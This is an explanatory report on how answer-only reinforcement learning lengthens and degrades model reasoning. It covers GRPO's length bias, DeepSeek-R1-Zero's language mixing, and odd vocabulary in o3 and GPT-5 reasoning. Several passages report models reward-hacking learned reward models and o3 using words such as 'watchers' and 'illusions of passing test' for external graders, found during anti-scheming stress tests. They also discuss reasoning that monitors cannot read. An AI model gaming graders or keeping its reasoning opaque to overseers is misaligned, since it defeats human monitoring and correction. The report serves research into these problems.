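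Rebuttals probably did not cause the difference. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which had no rebuttals, as after two-turn debates. It was also nearly as accurate reading two consultants' speeches side by side (75%) as reading a debate (77%). Arnesen and colleagues think that seeing both sides together during training helps the judge spot weak arguments. That alone may not prevent padding, since PairRM also compares answers in pairs and the models trained on its rankings still wrote longer answers.

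## Mixed languages and longer reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model it had trained with answer checkers. These evaluate only the final answer, unlike reward models and judges, which evaluate the text itself. The model became far better at mathematics, while its reasoning grew to about eight times its earlier length and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

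### Training without examples to imitate

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they thought human solutions, which often leave out the steps of checking and reconsidering, might limit what the model could discover. They instead trained the base model with reinforcement learning alone, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

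The team used a short prompt to tell the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to getting the right answer (or writing code that passed its tests) and to using the tags. The team avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs.

The model still had worked solutions to draw on from its pretraining text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

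### Comparing answers within a group

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers (16 for R1-Zero).
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, rᵢ.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where both statistics come from the rewards in the group.
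4. The update makes every token more probable in answers with a positive advantage, and less probable in answers with a negative one.

If 4 of 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a right answer gets the same advantage, including any that are useless or in another language. If all 16 answers are right, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

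Earlier methods usually trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* writes the full objective as

(1/G) · Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) · Σₜ [min(kᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(kᵢₜ) · Aᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and kᵢₜ is the new probability of its token t divided by the old one. The clip function keeps that ratio within a set range, so that one batch of answers can't move the policy too far. The last term is the usual KL penalty, estimated at each token.

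The penalty was weak in R1-Zero's training, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The latest policy also replaced the reference model every 400 steps during the 10,400-step run so, as with DPO in rounds, the penalty never applied to the total distance from the original model.

Where the KL penalty appears in the formula also affects length. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, and Guo and colleagues note that this may limit length. Suppose the policy differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.04. PPO then subtracts a total of 0.4 from the reward for a 1,000-token answer and 4 for a 10,000-token answer, and 4 is more than the reward for a correct answer. The GRPO objective above averages over an answer's tokens, so the penalty is 0.0004 for both answers.

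### How the reasoning changed

On AIME 2024, a competition for US high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. To measure how training changed the length of R1-Zero's answers, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to the base model and to R1-Zero and counted the characters in each answer, including the reasoning. (They are a different team from the one that added a length term to DPO.)

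| Average characters | Base model | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |
| Answers in the wrong format | 881 | 7,870 |

Some of the new text came from the model reconsidering its work. In one example, it wrote partway through its algebra, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Guo and colleagues counted words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000.

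Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" in some of its answers before reinforcement learning. Reward training made these phrases more frequent, much as RLHF lengthened answers in models that already wrote some long ones.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. It could readily use both languages because its pretraining text was mostly in English and Chinese, and every training question was in one or the other. Guo and colleagues don't say how often R1-Zero's answers mixed languages, but they do report that it scored 46.6% on following explicit format instructions, compared with 83.3% for the later model, DeepSeek-R1.

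### Mixing by bilingual people and by models

Switching languages is not always drift. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) points out that bilingual people often do it on purpose mid-conversation. Someone who reads both languages might easily follow R1-Zero's reasoning when someone who reads only one could not. If drift were measured by KL(human language ‖ model), the amount would depend on whose language was used as the standard.

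Li and colleagues studied models that reason in Chinese and English, and traced the language mixing mainly to RLVR. Forcing a model to use one language lowered its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm the reasoning. Using its predictions to guide the model's choice of language raised accuracy by 2.92 points. Some switches were therefore useful, but training for right answers had not removed all the harmful ones.

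The 5.6-point drop probably overstates how much a model must lose by using a single language. Li and colleagues imposed the restriction while the model was generating text, after it had learned in training to rely on both languages. A model restricted to one language during training can learn other ways to reach the answer.

### Readable examples and a language reward

DeepSeek-R1 was the company's attempt to keep R1-Zero's reasoning ability in a form that users would like. Its training had four stages:

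1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with answer checkers and a reward for using the right language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, of which some 600,000 contained reasoning from the second stage.
4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, with the checkers, the language reward and, near the end, reward models for human preferences.

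The examples for the first stage came from R1-Zero. The team sampled several solutions to each problem and kept those with a right answer and a readable layout. Annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest similarly, and people checked the results. The rewriting also translated the reasoning into the language of the question and favoured "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this style is their own design and may lead users to trust the model too much.

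The language reward in the second and fourth stages is

R_language = words in the target language / all words

counted over the chain of thought. The team added it directly to the other rewards. A right answer whose reasoning is half in the target language thus gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, leaving aside the format reward. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in the target language gets 1. Accuracy usually matters more, but a right answer written wholly in another language would only tie with that wrong one.

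GRPO can amplify small differences in this reward. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are right, and half of them have 98% of their words in the target language while the other half have 100%. The mean language reward is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A question that the model gets right half the time produces advantages of the same size, so once the model has mastered a question, a few foreign words can be penalized as heavily as a wrong answer was earlier.

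To test the effect of the language reward, Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with and without the reward. Without it, the model steadily mixed languages more in its reasoning. With it, the model's use of the target language stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores were slightly lower. Nobody has shown that the loss would be the same for the full model.

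The reward measures only which language the words belong to, so reasoning in clipped or cryptic English would earn the full reward, just as fluent English with the wrong meaning got a high language-model score in the translation game. Other parts of the training had to address readability. For the third stage, the team also removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

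The last stage used preference rewards only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. To limit length bias, it was trained on pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers were similar in length. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated, explains that the stages are in this order because new reasoning skills are fragile and need to be solid before preference training begins.

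### What readability cost

The table shows the model's results at each of these stages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA is a test of graduate-level science, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
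| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

After stage 1, the model scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points below it on CNMO. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of examples. Later training raised the model above R1-Zero on AIME, but the final model was still 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 behind on GPQA. This looks like an alignment tax in Askell and colleagues' sense, but the readable examples may not be the only cause, because the two models' training differed in many other ways.

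A Nature Asia summary of the paper's *Nature* version lists occasional language mixing among DeepSeek-R1's remaining limitations. For instance, the model might reason and reply in English to a question in a language other than Chinese or English.

### How dividing by length rewards long mistakes

Guo and colleagues interpret the growth in length as the model learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argue that part of it may come from the factor 1/|oᵢ| in GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens.

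Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If it has 100 tokens, the update pushes each token down with a strength of 0.01. If it has 1,000 tokens, the strength is only 0.001, so a longer wrong answer is penalised less per token. With an advantage of +1, each token of a right answer is pushed up with a strength of 0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000. Training therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

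Two other studies link training on wrong answers to longer responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simplified method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained on right answers alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training only on right answers favours shorter responses, while training only on wrong answers favours longer ones.

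Liu and colleagues correct this with Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), which divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. With a constant of 1,000, every token in a wrong answer gets a push of −0.001, whatever the answer's length. They also stop dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

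In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward began to level off, while their growth slowed under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was about the same. A small Llama model with extra training in mathematics gave similar results.

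The team found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. Several groups had used that software to reproduce the growth in length and had taken the growth as a sign of better reasoning, so their results may contain the bias too.

The evidence that this bias affected R1-Zero is weaker. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, unlike the one in *DeepSeekMath*. If R1-Zero's training followed the printed version, it did not have this bias. The character counts also suggest that the bias was not the main cause of the longer answers. If it had been, wrong answers should have grown more than right ones, but they were 1.67 times as long as right ones in the base model and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. This comparison is rough because R1-Zero's mistakes came mostly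 from harder problems and the counts leave out answers that hit the length limit.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

There is some evidence that R1-Zero used the extra length. At step 8,200, the team raised the answer limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. There was no parallel run with the old limit, but the timing suggests that it had been cutting off useful reasoning.

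Liu and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison between two models built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, averaged 28.5 on five mathematics tests with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 54.7 with a limit of 8,000. The other, which they trained with Dr. GRPO to work within 3,000 tokens, averaged 51.4 under that limit. A model that has learned to reason at length does much worse when its reasoning is cut short, but another model can learn to do nearly as well within a much lower token limit.

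Self-reflection is also an unreliable sign of accuracy. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each of many problems and compared those that contained self-reflection with those that didn't. On nearly half of the problems, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate. Self-reflection might still help during training, if trying alternatives leads the model to solutions it can then learn from.

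In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of handling length while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 30% on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO. The standard reward counted any answer that exceeded the length limit as wrong, which could penalize sound reasoning for being long. Leaving those answers out of the update raised the score to 36%.

They later added a gradual length penalty. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens, falls linearly to −1 at 20,480, and stays at −1 beyond that, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. This penalty and a looser upper limit on how fast rare tokens can become more probable together raised the score to 41%. The best results came from allowing long answers and discouraging only extreme length.

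Yu and colleagues also changed the division by length. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, but dividing by each answer's length made the penalty on those tokens tiny, and answers grew too long and too random. Their version divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token of gibberish counts equally in a short answer and a long one. This added only one point on AIME, but it made training more stable. The full method reached 50%, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by the R1-Zero method.

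### Why later recipes drop the KL penalty

DAPO has no KL penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the initial model, whereas a model learning long reasoning has to move far from it. Liu and colleagues give a different reason for dropping the penalty. A policy can exploit a reward model by drifting into text unlike the reward model's training data, but an answer checker is just as reliable on such text. Dropping the penalty also frees the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

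Other recipes soon dropped the penalty too. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, follows DAPO in omitting it, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it "to encourage exploration". *Reasoning Curriculum* also avoids format rewards, so it rewards only correctness.

These arguments show that the policy is unlikely to fool the checker about the answer, but not that its reasoning will stay readable. Without the KL penalty, which is the case Sullivan and Koller analyse formally, no term in the GRPO objective directly penalises unusual wording. But R1-Zero mixed languages even with the penalty, so dropping a weak penalty with a moving reference removes little protection. DAPO's published samples are in ordinary English, including a passage where the model stops to "rethink about the dihedral angle".

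Dropping the penalty may also narrow the range of answers the model gives. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that preventing this depends on which divergence is used, and proposes alternatives to the usual reverse KL, including forward KL.

Practice still varied in 2026. *PrAg-PO* (2026) keeps a KL term and weights all tokens in a group equally, an option that it says most reinforcement learning libraries now offer. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL term but still divides by each answer's length. A recent model may therefore have been trained with the bias that Liu and colleagues described a year earlier.

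Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, collects experience from training runs on one or a few processors. The book treats Dr. GRPO and DAPO as standard variants to choose between and has a separate chapter on the hidden length bias. It recommends supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did for R1 but not for R1-Zero. Verma advises checking answer length, the randomness of the policy and the spread of rewards when a run becomes unstable. The reward alone is a poor guide, since in one of Verma's runs it rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

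## Hard-to-read reasoning in frontier models

DeepSeek published samples of R1-Zero's reasoning, but the developers of most leading models show users only a summary of the chain of thought. Since 2025, a few outside researchers have read unedited text from OpenAI's models. They found familiar words used where they make no sense, and sentences that stop before the last word. Everyone else sees only the excerpts that these researchers or the developers publish, and no outsider can rerun the training, so the evidence that the language drifted is stronger than the evidence for why it did.

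### Recurring words in o3

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared in o3's reasoning and in web text from 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the reasoning. Even with a ratio that large, a word can be a small share of the text. If a word made up one in ten million words on the web, 60,000 times that rate would be six words in every thousand.

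Bronson Schoen, the lead author, gave more detail in a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. The odd words were at first about as common as they are on the web, then became far more common during capabilities training, the reinforcement learning that comes before any safety training. They appeared more often per token of reasoning on GPQA's science questions than on tests of the model's alignment, so the strange scenarios in those tests can't be the main cause. The mix of odd words also varied by task, with "illusions" constant in some and "marinade" more common in others.

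By Schoen's informal estimate, these words make sense about a third of the time. The table gives readings that sometimes fit.

| Word | Possible reading |
|---|---|
| craft | Write the reply that the user will see |
| illusions | A false appearance, as in "illusions of passing test" |
| vantage | Often nothing, as in "They can inspect vantage of conversation" |
| watchers, scoreboard | Whoever or whatever checks the answer |
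| Redwood | Almost anything to do with AI safety or testing |

Apollo's researchers first tried to work out what each word stood for, but the meanings depended too much on context. The model also repeated "disclaim" and "illusions" in loops with no apparent purpose. In one case it wrote that it needed to "get marinade out of my brain".

A 2026 OpenAI post co-written by Schoen tracked some plainer words through training. Early on, "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare and usually referred to something inside the task's story. Later they were more common and more often meant a grader outside it. The name of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had become a general label and appeared more often than "OpenAI".

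A frequency count easily picks out "illusions". The researchers found the new use of "watchers" only through extensive reading, because the word can look normal in any one sentence. In Lazaridou and colleagues' terms, the new use of "watchers" is semantic drift, while the loops are structural drift.

### Missing words in GPT-5

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found passages in GPT-5's reasoning with almost no recoverable content. One that Sullivan and Koller reprint has short lines such as "Ear illusions" and "But forging above", some ending in stray quotation marks. It then moves on to "Now final code steps", though the earlier lines reach no clear conclusion. Schoen describes a similar pattern in GPT-5 and later models, which often leave a blank and quotation marks where the last word of a sentence should be, so a reader can tell that the model has to remember something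 but not what it is.

In November 2025, METR examined 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later programming model. It again found non-standard language, with limited evidence that there was less of it than before, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions. In one transcript, the model considers reusing old solutions to programming problems and writes that some may be invalid because of "banned crates or code illusions". (Crates are packages of code in the Rust language.) The rest of that passage drops articles and verbs but is easy to follow. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR understood that the review covered only confidential information, and did not change its conclusions as a result.

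### Accuracy without the illegible parts

Text that people can't read might still help the model. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) scored the reasoning of several models, giving higher scores to less readable text. R1-Zero scored 4.59 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.30, so by this measure DeepSeek's work on readability changed little. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, scored 3.78. Smaller models trained to imitate R1 scored about 3.3. Their lower scores fit the idea behind seeded iterated learning, that imitation passes on regular habits more readily than odd strings, but DeepSeek also filtered the training examples, which may also explain the lower scores.

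Jose then removed the illegible parts of the reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller report that accuracy fell considerably. They infer that the text is useful to the model and in that sense legible to it. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that the model relied on something in those parts once it had written them. Plain English in the same place might have worked just as well.

The words may not need to carry meaning. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so every extra token, even a dot, lets it do more computation before it has to answer. Schoen notes that OpenAI's models since GPT-5 sometimes write long runs of dots, and that experiments on open models found some benefit from tokens like these. Two further tests would help separate the possibilities, one replacing each illegible passage with a dot for each token and the other replacing it with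 a plain-English paraphrase. If the dots preserved accuracy, the passage had probably helped only by adding computation.

### Shorthand and filler

Some of the odd vocabulary works like shorthand. "Let's craft" often marks the point where the model stops reasoning and starts preparing its reply. Schoen compares the text to notes on a phone, which make sense to their writer but are barely intelligible to anyone else.

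The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, suggested to Schoen that a length penalty could produce notes like that. But the same models copy out whole questions word for word, which a strong length penalty should have stopped first. Using "illusions" for many different things is also poor shorthand, since it saves little space and makes the notes ambiguous.

The alternative is that much of the text is filler that the reward never removes. The GRPO example from the previous section had 4 right answers (advantage 1.73 each) and 12 wrong ones (−0.58 each). If "illusions" appears once in half of the right answers and once in half of the wrong ones, the updates cancel out. If by chance it appears once in three right answers and once in five wrong ones, the updates add up to 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 ≈ 2.3, and the word becomes more likely even though it had no effect on the answers.

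But chance would make a word rarer as often as more common, so it can't explain why so many odd words became more common together. One possible explanation is that they tend to appear in long, exploratory answers that are right more often. The idea that these words are filler also doesn't explain why "watchers" came to refer more and more to outside graders.

Schoen combines the two accounts, guessing that the words begin to repeat for some unknown reason and that the model sometimes makes use of them. Schoen expects the result to be much closer to noise than to an elaborate code. This guess fits the estimate that a third of the uses make sense, and it allows for a drop in accuracy when the text is removed.

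### Inherited habits and sampling errors

The word "illusions" appears in the reasoning of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The later models may have learned it from text that earlier ones wrote, or all three may have started from the same pretrained model. Neither explains how the habit began in o3, which at first used such odd words no more often than they appear on the web.

Later stages of training can make a model's reasoning harder to read. Schoen attributes most of o3's long loops of "disclaim" and "illusions" to the safety training that followed capabilities training, even though the safety training included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text. Before safety training, the reasoning was already hard to read but had far fewer loops.

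Sampling errors could also produce nonsense. A model occasionally samples a very unlikely token and may then repeat what it has just written. Poor settings at a company that hosts the model would make this more common. Some people who have used DeepSeek-R1 extensively find its reasoning mostly readable, and hosting problems were one suggested explanation for Jose's results. Such errors might account for an isolated loop, but they don't explain why the same few words keep recurring in o3, become more common during training and vary with the task.

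Separating these causes would require repeating o3's training with one stage changed, which only OpenAI could do. Outsiders can study OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b directly, but it does not have the same degraded language. Sullivan and Koller instead made controlled comparisons with small models.

### Human shorthand or a new language

A model can produce hard-to-read reasoning without having invented a language, and *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, sets out several possible explanations.

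DeepSeek-V3.2 can help test whether hard-to-read reasoning saves tokens, because its reasoning is public and its training included a length penalty. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its sentences lose verbs and even spaces as the reasoning goes on. The abbreviations often save no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while the model's "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. Restoring the full words in one 92-token passage shortens it to 89 tokens. A code that had evolved to save tokens would not use such abbreviations, but a model imitating people's hurried notes might.

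The model's occasional Chinese phrases support the same view. One contains a wrong character that sounds like the right one, a common mistake when people type Chinese by pronunciation. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

This argument works less well for o3, since people's notes don't contain strings like "disclaim illusions". Even some researchers who doubt that models are inventing languages find o3 unusually hard to read. Text can also be hard to follow even when it has a human origin. The new use of the English word "watchers" is a small extension of the old one, but a reader who doesn't know about the change could misunderstand the sentence.

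### Later models

Evidence on whether newer models write more readable reasoning is mixed. Schoen has described the reasoning of some newer GPT-5 models as much closer to an assistant's polished English. But Apollo's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in context, but they were more common where the reasoning was stuck in loops.

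In 2026, researchers also extracted raw reasoning from several companies' models by a method that no longer works. The phrase "Let's craft" was still common in that reasoning. Schoen told The Cognitive Revolution about one passage in which a model wrote that it had no solution, then wrote "Gloom" and moved on.

More readable reasoning could mean that developers have fixed whatever produced the odd words, or that they trained the reasoning itself towards ordinary English. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models is comparatively readable. But Anthropic has said that reward training acted directly on the reasoning of models before Claude 4.5, and that later models learned from examples of the earlier ones' reasoning. Claude's readable English is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a reward depends only on the answer.

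OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no sign that the model hides reasoning within ordinary, unrelated text, which counts against an elaborate private code. It also reports that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured by how long people take, may have grown about tenfold. Neither finding measures readability, but because Astra can do more without written reasoning, even clear reasoning may record less of how it reached its answer.

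## A proof and a small-model test of drift under answer-only rewards

Only OpenAI could retrain o3 with one stage changed, so Sullivan and Koller studied the cause of drift in other ways. In their October 2026 paper, they proved what an answer-only reward permits and trained models small enough to compare reward training directly with supervised fine-tuning. The proofs hold under the paper's assumptions, but they establish less about readability than readers might expect from the word "drift".

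### Drift in the working and the answer together

Let P be the distribution of what people write and π the model's distribution. A reply to a question x consists of a chain of thought z and an answer y. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

LD(π) = average over x of KL(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))

The measure includes the answer so that it registers a change of meaning even when the wording stays the same. For example, a model might write out the usual working for 12 and then answer 15. The proofs assume that people, the training data and the starting model all give every possible reply a nonzero probability.

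### Unlimited drift under an answer-only reward

The first theorem treats a reward-training run as any series of checkpoints, π₀ to πₙ, along which the expected reward never falls. Over all such runs,

sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

where "sup" means the least upper bound. However much drift one names, some run exceeds it without losing reward.

The proof constructs such a run. For each question, take the chain of thought that people are least likely to write and attach the right answer to it. Let π* be a policy that always gives this reply, and mix it with the starting model:

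πₙ = (1/(n+1)) · π₀ + (1 − 1/(n+1)) · π*

As n grows, the model gives the strange reply almost every time, and the reward approaches its maximum. Every other reply becomes rarer, so the drift keeps rising. At n = 999, ordinary replies are a thousand times rarer than at the start, which adds about log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the drift.

The proof doesn't show that real updates would follow this path. Sullivan and Koller accept this, writing that the reward makes drift possible but does not itself cause it. The proof also applies to ordinary text. If π* answered each question with one textbook solution in perfect English, all other replies would become just as rare, and the drift would again grow without limit.

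### A limit under supervised fine-tuning

The second theorem covers supervised runs in which the loss on the data distribution D never rises. In these runs, LD(πₙ) never exceeds a finite number γ. The loss equals KL(D ‖ πₙ) plus a constant, so the model can't end up further from the data than it started.

The rest of the proof converts distance from the data into distance from human language. If r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest values of the ratio P/D, then for each question

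KL(P ‖ πₙ) ≤ KL(P ‖ D) + r_max · KL(D ‖ πₙ) + r_max − r_min

The right-hand side stays finite but may be enormous. If people write some reply a million times as often as it occurs in the data, the limit is around a million nats or more. Sullivan and Koller note that a particular supervised run could drift more than a reward-training run on the same task.

The theorem also concerns the whole distribution from which the data were drawn. A model that memorises a finite training set can lower its loss on those examples while becoming unable to produce much of what else people write. The ratio P/D is then infinite for every reply missing from the set, so the theorem does not rule out this loss.

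### Whether limiting drift must lower the reward

According to the third theorem, for every limit ε on drift there is a larger finite limit δ such that

highest reward with LD ≤ ε < highest reward with LD ≤ δ

The proof starts from a policy that always answers correctly. People sometimes answer wrongly, so this policy gives zero probability to some replies that people write, and its drift is infinite. The best policy with drift of at most ε must therefore be a different one. Mixing a little of the always-correct policy into that best policy raises its reward. The mixture's drift must exceed ε, since otherwise the mixture would beat the best policy within the limit. Its drift is still finite because it keeps some probability on every reply.

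The infinity comes from the missing wrong answers. Odd wording plays no part in it. An identity in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes it possible to separate the two. The paper applies it to a reference model and a policy, but the algebra is the same for people and a model:

LD = KL(people's accuracy ‖ model's accuracy) + h · KL(P⁺ ‖ π⁺) + (1 − h) · KL(P⁻ ‖ π⁻)

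h is the share of human replies that are correct, and the plus and minus signs restrict each distribution to correct and incorrect replies, respectively. The first term compares only how often each distribution gives correct replies, and the other two compare the wording of the replies.

Suppose a model words its right and wrong answers exactly as people word theirs, and differs from people only in being right more often. The last two terms are then zero. The table shows the model's drift in nats.

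| Model's accuracy | People are right 90% of the time | People are right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 6.8 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 | 13.6 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The theorem is true, but it does not show that high reward requires text that people can't read. On a task that most people can do, the model can be right 99.9% of the time with less than 0.4 nats of drift and no unusual sentences. A model that always answers correctly in perfect English counts as an extreme case of drift.

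The same 2026 paper proves that the conflict disappears if the penalty applies only to changes in the wording of right answers, because the policy can then still earn the full reward. At the optimum, the policy always answers correctly, and its right answers appear in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They consider a model that keeps writing the working people write on a frontier task, where most human attempts fail, but now gives right answers. Its right answers then follow wrong working, so they argue that the working must have changed its meaning even though the words are the same. This matters most in the table's right-hand column, where people are right 1% of the time. Many of those right answers may be lucky guesses after a bad argument, and preserving the wording of those replies would preserve the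 bad arguments.

But a model could also find a new, correct argument and write it in ordinary English. This would count as drift because people would rarely write that argument, even though a competent reader could follow it.

A right answer after wrong working also doesn't show that the working has a new meaning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on school mathematics with solutions swapped between unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid solution but still answered 82% of problems of a familiar kind correctly. Even when a model was trained on valid solutions, 31.6% of its right answers to the hardest problems came with invalid working. The paper cautions that useful reasoning may have happened inside the network. If so, the written working may have had little to do with the answer, which is a different problem from a private language.

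### What a KL penalty changes

The theorem about unlimited drift assumes that only the reward guides training. A KL penalty changes the result at the optimum. The derivation below is this report's own, not Sullivan and Koller's. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and starts from the penalised optimum, π* = ρ · exp(r/β) / Z.

1. Take logarithms: log(P/π*) = log(P/ρ) + log Z − r/β.
2. Average over what people write: KL(P ‖ π*) = KL(P ‖ ρ) + log Z − E_P[r]/β.
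3. E_P[r] is at least 0 and Z is at most exp(1/β), so **KL(P ‖ π*) ≤ KL(P ‖ ρ) + 1/β**.

With β = 0.1, the optimum can have at most 10 nats more drift than the reference model. The increase is often far smaller. For example, if the reference is right half the time and people are right 90% of the time, the second line gives 0.31 nats. With β = 0.001, the value used in R1-Zero's training, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is too high to protect against drift in practice.

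A policy can still exceed the limit on its way to the optimum. If it completely stops producing one rare wrong answer, its drift becomes infinite, but its reward rises slightly and the penalty barely changes, because reverse KL penalizes a policy only slightly for text it stops producing.

A forward penalty, β · KL(ρ ‖ π), would close this gap. Any policy that does at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective must have KL(ρ ‖ π) ≤ 1/β. The conversion used for supervised fine-tuning, with ρ in place of D, then gives a finite limit on the policy's drift at every checkpoint.

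The penalty lowers reward somewhat even at the optimum. If the reference model is right with probability q, the formula in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives the optimum's accuracy as σ(log(q/(1 − q)) + 1/β), where σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. For q = 6% and β = 0.1, the accuracy is 99.9%, so in theory the tax, measured in lost reward, can be tiny.

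### Guessing the answer from part of the working

Sullivan and Koller ran the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, three base models trained only to predict text. The task was GSM8K, a set of math word problems that comes with human-written solutions, so it suits both kinds of training. They trained each model five times on the solutions and five times using DAPO with a reward for correct answers, for a total of 30 runs.

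They measured legibility as a stand-in for drift. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three small chat models to read the part before the cut and guess the final answer without seeing the question. If the working shows $12 spent on notebooks and $4 on pens, for example, a reader can guess 16 before the sum appears. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the working, even when that answer was wrong, so the test measured whether readers could follow the working, not whether it was sound.

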